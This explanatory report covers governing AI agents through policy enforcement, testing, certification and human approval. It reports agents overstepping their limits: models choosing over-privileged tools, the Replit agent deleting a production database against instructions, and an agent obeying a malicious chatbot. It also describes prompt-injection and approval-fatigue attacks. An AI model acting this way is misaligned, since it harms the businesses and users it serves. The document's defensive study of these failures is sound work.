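The shop could instead write limits such as "Never refund more than the customer paid" into the agent's instructions. This is easier, and the model would probably follow them most of the time, but the customer's story about the manager can sway it. The enforcement point doesn't receive the story, so it compares 150 with 60 and gets the same result every time.

IMDA recommends fixed rules over prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in a rule, such as harmful content, which a model may be better at recognising.

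Experiments support the preference for fixed rules. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. All six could complete the task, but three had more power than necessary. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database and skip the usual checks. The researchers made the first call to each of the narrower tools fail with a temporary error.

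Six of the eleven models chose a needlessly powerful tool in over 30% of the tasks before trying every narrower one. Failures of the narrower tools made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, in 13 after one narrower tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Training two smaller models to refuse harmful requests did not solve the problem, as one then used powerful tools only slightly less often and the other used them more.

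In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight models. In one version, they instructed the models to use the least powerful tool that would do the job and to retry after an error. In another, they also labelled each tool with its privilege level. The table shows how often four of the models used a needlessly powerful tool at any point in a task.

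| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The instruction clearly helped, but none of the four models stopped completely. Although Claude's figures were low, it completed only 32% of the tasks even with the instruction. It usually tried each narrower tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels and instructions are an easy addition to enforcement but cannot replace it.

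These percentages probably overstate how often the problem would occur in normal use, because every narrower tool failed on the first attempt and a powerful alternative was always available. A shop can prevent the problem by not giving its agent the powerful tools.

Training a model to use less authority works better than instructing it to do so. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and reduced the rate at which it exceeded its authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. They selected the training run they reported, so a typical run may do less well. If the rate applies per task, an agent that handles 1,000 cases a day would still exceed its authority about eight times daily. Tu and Tu say that such training does not replace permission checks.

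In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data, after he had repeatedly told it not to make changes without his permission. The agent could do this because it had write access to the live data and nothing outside the model stopped it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction can damage only test data, provided that it has no credentials for the live database.

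### Sorting actions by risk

Somebody still has to decide which actions an agent may take alone. Dayos, which sells office automation software, describes in IMDA's framework how it decided this for its own IT support. It replaced its ticketing system with an agent that reads each employee request and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before the launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos then used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

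| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms, without an engineer |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer has to approve |
| 10% | Changes to live software, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

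This is a sensible way to set permissions because it is based on the consequences of each action, so the same agent can have a lot of freedom with one ticket and none with the next. The third question is also useful, since requiring approval achieves little if nobody has the time or information to review the request.

The answers are less obvious than the table suggests. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, and the company can reset a password again. But an impostor who gets the agent to reset a password may read confidential files before anyone notices, and nobody can undo that. Dayos has a reviewer check a selection of the automated tickets every two weeks, which may be too late. An action's reversibility depends on whether the original setting can be restored and on what other people can do with the result.

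The case study is the company's own account, and Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on. According to the case study, which gives no error rates, the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The 60% figure is a share of tickets and doesn't measure how much of the engineers' work the agent took over, since password resets are presumably quicker than the tickets in the other tiers.

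The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents, rather than individual actions, into five levels of agency based on factors such as an agent's permissions, the data it uses and how closely people supervise it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review. Those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels may also need testing and a review by the team responsible for the company's overall systems. For the highest levels, MSD wants policies to be enforced automatically while the agent runs. It was still building this when IMDA published the case study, and planned to finish it before allowing those levels of autonomy.

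MSD's method is easier to manage in a company with many agents, because a team can classify each agent once and then knows which review it needs. It is less precise, though, because an agent that mostly answers questions but can delete records has to go through the strictest review for everything it does, unless the team removes the deletion tool or splits the agent in two. Dayos avoids this problem but has to classify every type of ticket and decide what happens when a new type appears. A company could combine the two methods by using levels to decide how thoroughly to review an agent and then writing separate rules for its actions.

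MSD also restricts agents that come with other companies' software. By default, such an agent can act only within its vendor's product. The vendor has presumably tested it there, but may never have tested it changing data in another company's system.

### How well does enforcement work?

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a policy enforcement point, and tested whether agents could still do their work with it. Progent checks the name of each tool and the values the agent sends to it. Like the refund policy above, it applies refusals before permissions and blocks anything that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

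Writing separate rules for every possible task would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any e-mails or web pages. An ordinary program then enforces the rules.

The researchers tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. The tasks in the first set, AgentDojo, involved banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% in this set, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in the second. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

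A simpler defence removed whole tools that the task did not seem to need. It blocked more of the useful work and also let more attacks through, since an agent that has to e-mail one colleague needs the e-mail tool, and without a rule about recipients it can e-mail anyone.

The results do not cover harmful actions that the rules permit. The evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel, because no permission rule could distinguish that booking from the right one. Progent also cannot check what an agent writes to its user. If a company installs it as a separate service between the agent and its tools, calls to tools built into the agent bypass it.

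*Progent* enforces policies reliably, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of *Progent*, points out that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. If whoever wrote the refund policy above had forgotten the open-case condition, the policy would allow $200 refunds to strangers, up to the daily cap.

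A second system, AgentSpec, lists what to stop. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a rule that makes the agent ask the user before transferring money to anyone outside the user's family. An action that no rule covers goes ahead, whereas Progent would block it.

In a test without AgentSpec, a simulated household robot completed 58.62% of the safe tasks and carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories. In the worst category, breaking and dropping things, it carried out 78.57% of them. With AgentSpec, the robot carried out no dangerous instructions and completed 54.26% of the safe tasks, about 7% fewer than before. The checks took only milliseconds.

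The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, and a company cannot know all the dangers in advance. When a language model wrote rules for a coding agent from a sample of cases, the rules caught about 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases.

### Tasks that turn out to need more

Narrow permissions also block legitimate work. Under the refund policy, a customer who gets a refund for one broken glass and finds another the next day cannot get a second refund, because rule 1 allows only one per order. A customer who has closed his card account cannot get his money without an employee's help. The shop could add rules for both cases, but each addition makes the policy longer and gives the agent more ways to make a mistake.

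Limiting an agent's authority is even harder when nobody can know at the start what a task will require. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an e-mail from Alice. At first the agent only needs permission to find that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent e-mails to be posted on Slack, so the agent also needs permission to read those e-mails and post to Slack. Refusing these permissions would make the task impossible. But one of the other e-mails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests for more authority arrive by e-mail, and the agent may not be able to tell Alice's request from the malicious one.

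Progent can reduce an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to extend them. After a step that may have changed what the task needs, a language model proposes a new policy. A solver, which is a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can be true, then compares it with the old one. Progent accepts the change automatically only if the old policy *P* already allowed every call that the new policy *P*′ allows. In set notation, this is *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A* is the set of calls a policy allows. Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one.

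In the example, permission to read e-mails and post to Slack is an extension, so someone has to approve it. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict the agent's messages to that name without approval. Permission to e-mail the stranger would be another extension, which the approver can refuse.

Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests were extensions, so a person would rarely have had to intervene. When the original rules stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. The main result, a 1.0% success rate for attacks, comes from a version that accepted every extension automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Refusing every extension stopped slightly more attacks. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and all extensions, but the researchers assumed the reviewer understood security well. An employee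 who has to approve requests all day may do worse.

The reviewer also has to understand the task. SC Media argues that a company's security team can enforce permissions but usually cannot tell why an agent needs to change a particular database. In the shop, the complaints department would know whether a second refund for the same order is reasonable. SC Media therefore recommends that the department using an agent justify the agent's permissions, while the security team sets the technical standards. It also recommends removing extra permissions as soon as the task is finished and checking every quarter which of its permissions each agent has used.

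## How is an agent tested and approved before release?

Before the refund agent deals with real customers, the shop has to test it on complaints to find out how often it makes a wrong decision within its limits. The results then go to a certification gate, a point in the lifecycle that an agent may pass only with stated evidence and a recorded approval.

### Testing in an environment that responds

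A fraud team tests its models on held-out labelled payments from the past, which a model's score cannot change. The team can therefore run several models on the same set and compare their results directly.

Old complaints are less useful for testing an agent than for testing a predictive model. Suppose an employee once asked for a photo of a broken lamp and the customer sent one. If the agent instead asks when the parcel arrived, the record contains no reply. The shop therefore has to build an environment that can respond, with a copy of the order database, a refund service that records payments without sending money, and a simulated customer. A second language model can play the customer from a short description of her problem. After each run, the team resets the environment so the next one starts from the same state.

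The test's value depends on how closely this environment matches live conditions. If the simulated refund service never times out, the team won't learn how the agent responds when the real one times out. IMDA recommends testing with tools and systems that behave as they would in live use, but warns against giving an untested agent access to anything that affects the real world.

Google and three Singaporean government agencies, including IMDA, had to balance these aims when they tested computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen like a person. In one project, the agent ran safety tests on other companies' chatbots. The testers had it work with real chatbots, some in separate test installations, to see how it handled slow loading and usage limits. They also built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. In some runs, the agent obeyed and opened an arbitrary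 web address. A fixed list of questions and answers would not have revealed this, because the harmful instructions came in reply to the agent's own actions.

### What the tests cover

IMDA suggests testing whether an agent completes its task, calls its tools correctly, follows policy and copes with errors. An agent with access to customer data must also be tested on whether it stays within its authority. The table gives an example of each test for the refund agent.

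| Property | Test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | A customer reports a broken $120 lamp | The database shows one refund of $120 |
| Tool calls | The same complaint | The agent read the right order first and filled in the refund fields correctly |
| Policy | A customer wants $640 back for a sofa | The agent asks an employee and doesn't promise the money beforehand |
| Recovery | The refund service pays but returns an error | The agent checks the refund's status before it tries again |
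| Scope | A customer asks for her neighbour's delivery address | The agent neither looks it up nor reveals it |

A program can compare database entries and tool calls with the expected ones. The promise to the sofa customer is free text, so a person or another language model has to read it. IMDA recommends matching the method to each part of a run and also judging the whole run.

The trace can help explain a failure. In another of the Singaporean projects, an agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the application did not need. Sometimes its logged reasoning was that the details were relevant, and sometimes that it had to pass on all the information it had. A model's written reasoning may not reveal the cause of its behaviour, but here the testers could use it to identify two specific instructions to try.

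Testing whether an agent stays within its scope takes more than one question. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, would reveal data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts with access to different parts of the business. Over several messages, they asked increasingly indirect questions, such as a property employee's question about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to an authorised account, because even a vague reply can contain the real figure.

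The shop should run its own scope tests with the simulated refund service, both with and without the policy enforcement point. The tests with it show whether the whole system is safe, while those without it show how often the agent attempts a forbidden refund, and therefore how much damage a gap in the rules could do.

### Success on every run

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time. IMDA therefore recommends running each test several times, including with slight changes to the input.

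If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is almost 100%. A seller who reports the best of eight attempts could therefore give a much higher success rate for the same agent than a buyer who needs all eight to work.

The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. If the agent always handles nine of ten types of complaint correctly and always fails on the other, its average is 90%, and it passes all eight runs for 90% of the types. If it always succeeds on half of the types and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, its average is still 90%, but it would be expected to pass all eight runs for only 58% of the types.

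The shop can send the tenth type of complaint to an employee and let the first agent handle the rest. The second agent fails unpredictably on half of its work, so the shop would have to check each of those runs or find a better agent. The team can tell the two agents apart only by repeating each test.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Some failures are so serious that the team hopes to see none in testing, but a short test with no failures is weak evidence that they are rare. An agent with a true failure rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* independent runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

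| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that completes five runs without failing could still fail almost half the time. Even if only 1 in 10,000 runs ended in a serious failure, a shop with 1,000 complaints a day would have one about every ten days.

If the agent fails once in 300 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault and rerun the test on the same 300 complaints, a clean result may only show that they have fixed those cases. They need new complaints to find out whether the agent has improved in general.

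Developers of driverless cars met this problem earlier. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

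That calculation assumes a perfect record. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used real crash data and a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes to estimate a much lower figure: a few million miles would usually be enough. But his estimate for Sweden was 1.9 billion miles, because human drivers there already have so few fatal crashes. The two studies' totals are not directly comparable because their methods and criteria differ, but in both, safety is much harder to demonstrate when failures are rare.

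Testing an agent on simulated refunds costs much less than driving test miles on a road. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) reports a cost of $0.0084 per interaction for an agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and $0.0105 each time another model judges an answer. At those prices, 30,000 interactions would cost $252, and judging each one ten times would add $3,150.

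Writing 30,000 different, realistic complaints is a bigger obstacle. Running 100 complaints 300 times each gives a precise failure rate for those 100 but is much less informative about how the agent will handle a new one. The judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly reports a failure in one run out of 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 runs, but an agent that just meets the target would fail about three times. If the judge misses real failures, an agent could pass the test without meeting the target.

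The bound also assumes that the test complaints resemble those the agent will receive. Honest customers may be fairly predictable, but a fraudster will look for a case the team didn't think of. The shop is therefore better off using a fixed limit to prevent the worst failures. If an enforcement point compares every refund with the purchase price, the team doesn't need thousands of runs to show that the agent never refunds too much. The team can test that rule as ordinary software and use the agent tests to measure more common mistakes.

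### Scores that depend on the grading

A test also needs a rule for what counts as success. If the grading program only checks whether the complaint has the status "resolved", an agent can pass by changing the status without paying the refund. Suppose the agent pays correctly in 70 of 100 runs and only changes the status in another 20. It scores 90% under that rule, but 70% if the program also checks for the payment. Even under the stricter rule, an agent that pays everyone would get full marks unless the test includes customers who should not get a refund.

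The team should choose its grading rule before the test, when nobody knows which rule would favour the agent. It should also read a sample of the traces marked successful, because they will include any run that fooled the grading program.

### A registry that enforces the gate

Once the shop has its results, it needs a way to keep an agent that failed its tests from reaching customers. The model registries that fraud teams use record which version is in production. Kang and Wang propose an agent registry that also controls the move to production and blocks any change of state without the required evidence. Their design has five states.

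| State | Meaning | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | For development only | Registration |
| Approved | Ready for a limited trial | The agent meets every numerical threshold |
| Published | In live use | The agent keeps meeting the thresholds, and a person signs off |
| Deprecated | Due for removal, with a warning to users | Scores fall, a newer version passes, or the last test is too old |
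| Retired | No longer in use | The grace period is over and nobody relies on the agent |

To be approved, an agent must score at least 0.90 for correctness and for its use of tools, 0.80 for faithfulness to its source material, and 0.70 for helpfulness. It must respond within 15 seconds and cause harm in no more than 5% of cases. The harm limit is generous for an agent that deals with the public, since it would allow 50 harmful cases a day in a shop that gets 1,000 complaints a day.

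The registry can also help enforce its decisions. When one agent searches for another to do part of a task, the registry returns only published agents, so a draft isn't given work this way. Someone who already knows the draft's address could still use it directly, unless the company also restricts access.

Kang and Wang tried the design on six agents that answered personnel questions with invented data. They built two agents on each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and gave each agent five prompts. Five of the six scored 1.000 for correctness. The sixth, a Nova Pro agent, scored 0.800, below the threshold of 0.90, but the results table marks it as passed and the paper lists it as approved.

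This agent should have remained a draft under the paper's rules. A later table gives Nova Pro a correctness score of 1.000. That score might come from a different set of questions, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Either the registry failed to apply its threshold or one of the tables is wrong. This matters because the paper's main claim for the design is that no agent can advance without satisfactory evidence.

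Even the perfect scores are weak evidence. If each answer is marked right or wrong, one mistake in five prompts gives a score of 0.80, so meeting a threshold of 0.90 requires no mistakes. An agent would have to answer all of 29 prompts correctly to support a success rate of 90% with 95% confidence, and complete 59 without harm to support the 5% limit. Kang and Wang acknowledge that they were testing the architecture and did not aim for statistically significant results.

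Cost is not a good reason to test an agent with only five prompts. Kang and Wang put the cost of evaluating each agent four times a month at $2.10, and using 59 prompts would raise it to about $25.

Nova Pro scored 0.733 for helpfulness on single questions, just above the threshold, but only 0.22 in conversations with several turns. Testing only single questions would have missed this problem. Because of the low score in longer conversations, the researchers kept both Nova Pro agents out of live use.

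Human sign-off is worth having because a reviewer could notice that a score of 0.800 is below a threshold of 0.90, or ask why an agent meant for conversations was tested only on single questions. The reviewer should record exactly which model, instructions, tools and permissions the team tested, because the results apply only to that combination. A later change to any of them may require new tests.

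### Release in phases

Real users will still do things that the tests did not include. Fraud teams deal with this by running a new model in shadow mode first. Shadow mode works less well for an agent. A shadow agent can propose a refund, but the customer's next message responds to what the employee did, so the agent's later steps no longer fit the conversation. The shop can compare the agent's first decision with the employee's, but it learns little about complete runs.

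A canary release is easier to adapt, since the shop can give the agent 1% of complaints at first. The shop can also start by allowing the agent fewer actions. IMDA suggests limiting who can use the agent at first, which tools it has and which systems it can reach, then relaxing these limits over time.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, used all three limits when it introduced coding assistants. In October 2025, after testing for common failures and attacks, it gave its own developers two assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in agent mode. It added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the developers could use the assistants only on systems that were not critical and held less sensitive data. The assistants also could not connect to Model Context Protocol servers, which would have given them access to outside tools.

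During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and built a way for developers to connect the assistants to approved servers from a sealed environment. It tested these controls by having people attack them. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA described the project, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. Access to outside tools starts with Figma, a design program, and expands to others based on demand and risk.

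This order is sensible because each new freedom comes after the controls it needs. GovTech also learned from the first phase that constant approval requests were a burden, so it let developers run some commands in a protected environment without approval. But the case study includes no failure rates and does not specify what result would have delayed the second phase. Without such a condition, a phased release can continue on schedule regardless of the results.

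A company that sets such a condition can still override its own test results, and outsiders may never hear of it. This is one argument for having someone else run the tests.

### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes that an outside body should certify how independently an agent may act. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Four of them largely match IMDA's four levels of human involvement. The extra one is level 3, at which the agent leads the work and consults the user for advice. At level 4 the user only confirms certain decisions or helps when the agent is stuck, and at level 5 the user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

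An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of instructions and tools, in a particular environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifying body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate.

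The essay suggests determining the level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent without a user and checks whether it reaches a target success rate. If it doesn't, the tester adds a user who only approves or rejects its decisions, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. For example, if the target is 90% and the refund agent completes 75% of cases alone, 84% with approvals and 93% with advice, it is at level 3.

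This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is supposed to state the agent's autonomy, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat as the designer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. An incompetent agent that never asks anyone before making a payment could be rated at a low level of autonomy, even though it acts with complete independence. A test for the certificate should also record whether the agent stops and asks when it is supposed to.

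A low level does not guarantee low risk either. According to the essay, an agent that can do something dangerous after one quick approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. A buyer would have to know what actions the agent can take as well as its level.

### AIUC-1 and its limits

Companies can pay to have their agents certified under AIUC-1, a private standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC-1 applies to particular agents, unlike the international standard ISO 42001, under which auditors certify how an organisation manages its AI.

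The applicant first decides which agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that helped develop the standard, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. AIUC staff look for gaps and help the company close them, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba (2026), one of the auditing firms, AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, while an accredited auditor examines the code, configuration and logs. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its technical tests every quarter. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026, and BSI offers an audit of a company's policies and controls under the same scheme (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

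Someone outside the company attacks the agent, and someone else checks whether the documented controls exist in the code. These checks are more demanding than a questionnaire that a seller fills in about its own product. Quarterly tests are also useful because agents and attacks change.

However, a large number of tests can give a misleading impression of certainty. UiPath, which sells automation software, announced in March 2026 that it had obtained the certificate after evaluations across more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The scenarios covered several UiPath products, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of failures. Even if one agent had passed 2,000 independent tests without a failure, the resulting 95% upper bound of 0.15% on its failure rate would not apply to ordinary use, because hostile scenarios are not a random sample of a customer's daily work.

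Another concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, sells the related insurance and helps applicants prepare. UiPath, which met the standard, is also a founding technical contributor to it. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too favourable. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This argument is reasonable if AIUC bears a large share of the losses, but it applies only to the kinds of harm that the insurance covers.

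Auditors have a similar incentive to be lenient, because the applicant chooses the auditor and may choose another next year. An outside partner could help. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AIUC has joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. Both organisations describe it as independent, but buyers will need to know which of them sets the rules and who can withdraw a certificate.

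Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. A private certificate does not automatically meet a legal duty to have an agent audited.

A shop that buys a certified refund agent will add its own returns policy, order database and payment limits. The certificate cannot show how often the agent will misread that policy, because nobody has tested the agent with it yet. The shop still has to test the agent on complaints from its own customers before releasing it.

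## How much can human approval of actions achieve?

In MLOps, people review flagged payments and new model versions, and one approval of a version covers thousands of later predictions. With an agent, a person may have to approve a single action mid-task, while the agent and the customer wait. The shop also gets less feedback on its reviewers' decisions than the bank does. If an investigator lets a fraudulent payment through, the card issuer will probably report it within weeks, but nobody will tell the shop that a customer did not deserve her $640 refund.

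### The four arrangements

The amount of work that approval takes depends on which of IMDA's four levels of human involvement the shop chooses. Suppose the refund agent takes 2,000 actions a day, most of them lookups and replies to customers. Fifty are refunds, and five of those are for more than $200.

| Arrangement | What an employee does | Approvals a day | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
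| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every lookup, reply and refund | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves every refund and can take over a conversation at any time | 50 | 25 minutes |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves refunds over $200 and helps when the agent gets stuck | 5 | 2.5 minutes |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may check refunds afterwards | 0 | None |

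The first arrangement would keep two employees busy all day, and they could probably do many of the lookups themselves in the same time. Thirty seconds is also too short to read a complaint, look at the photo and compare both with the order. If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing all 50 refunds takes more than four hours, while reviewing only the five large ones takes 25 minutes. The shop therefore has to reserve approval for steps that are costly or hard to undo.

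Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would not reduce the load enough. IMDA counts sending messages and making payments as irreversible, and this agent sends hundreds of messages a day. The shop also has to consider how much harm a mistake could do.

A reviewer also has to be available. If the only employee who can approve large refunds is at lunch, customers requesting them have to wait. IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action by default when it cannot reach a reviewer, which protects the shop's money but frustrates a customer who wants a refund for a broken sofa.

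### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. An employee with this bias may approve a wrong refund even first thing in the morning. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. An employee who might have caught the wrong refund in the morning may miss it after forty routine requests.

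Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on human approval in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

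Fatigue explains only part of this result, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few requests. Sending people fewer requests would help, but on these figures they would still make most of the mistakes.

The experiment may underestimate reviewers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

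Even an attentive reviewer may not have the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain them. A request to refund $640 for a sofa looks reasonable if the order and the price are correct, but the employee can't tell from the request that the customer has reported four broken sofas this year, or that the agent never looked at the photo.

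Coding agents have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). In one case, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. Because the analysis covers only failures, it doesn't show how often a user's refusal prevented one.

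Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. When it proposes a database backup, for instance, it says that the original database will stay unchanged. The explanation is easier to read than the command but may contain the same misunderstanding. IMDA's case study does not include a test of whether users make better decisions with these explanations.

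Attackers can also exploit reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. For example, a fraudster could send the shop dozens of ordinary complaints before the fraudulent one.

More approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who became less reliable as requests accumulated. More harmful actions got through when the reviewer saw every action than when an automated filter allowed some without review. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire this way, and nobody has yet measured the best rate of requests with real reviewers.

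### How often people step in

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had their agents follow a largely fixed sequence of tasks.

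At least in 2025, people checked on these agents after a small number of steps. The researchers recruited respondents through their own events and professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. A small number of steps also doesn't show that people reviewed the work well, since someone who looks at an agent's work every five steps and always clicks "approve" would count as closely involved.

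Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did instead of their answers to questions. Among Claude Code users who had joined since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

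The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible. If that share held for the refund agent, an employee who approved only irreversible actions would have 16 a day to approve instead of 2,000. It may not hold, because nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where few actions send anything to a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits.

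Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. Careful reviewers could also produce such a high rate, because if only one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. The survey covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords and other secrets, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without looking closely.

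Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, and the gap remained.

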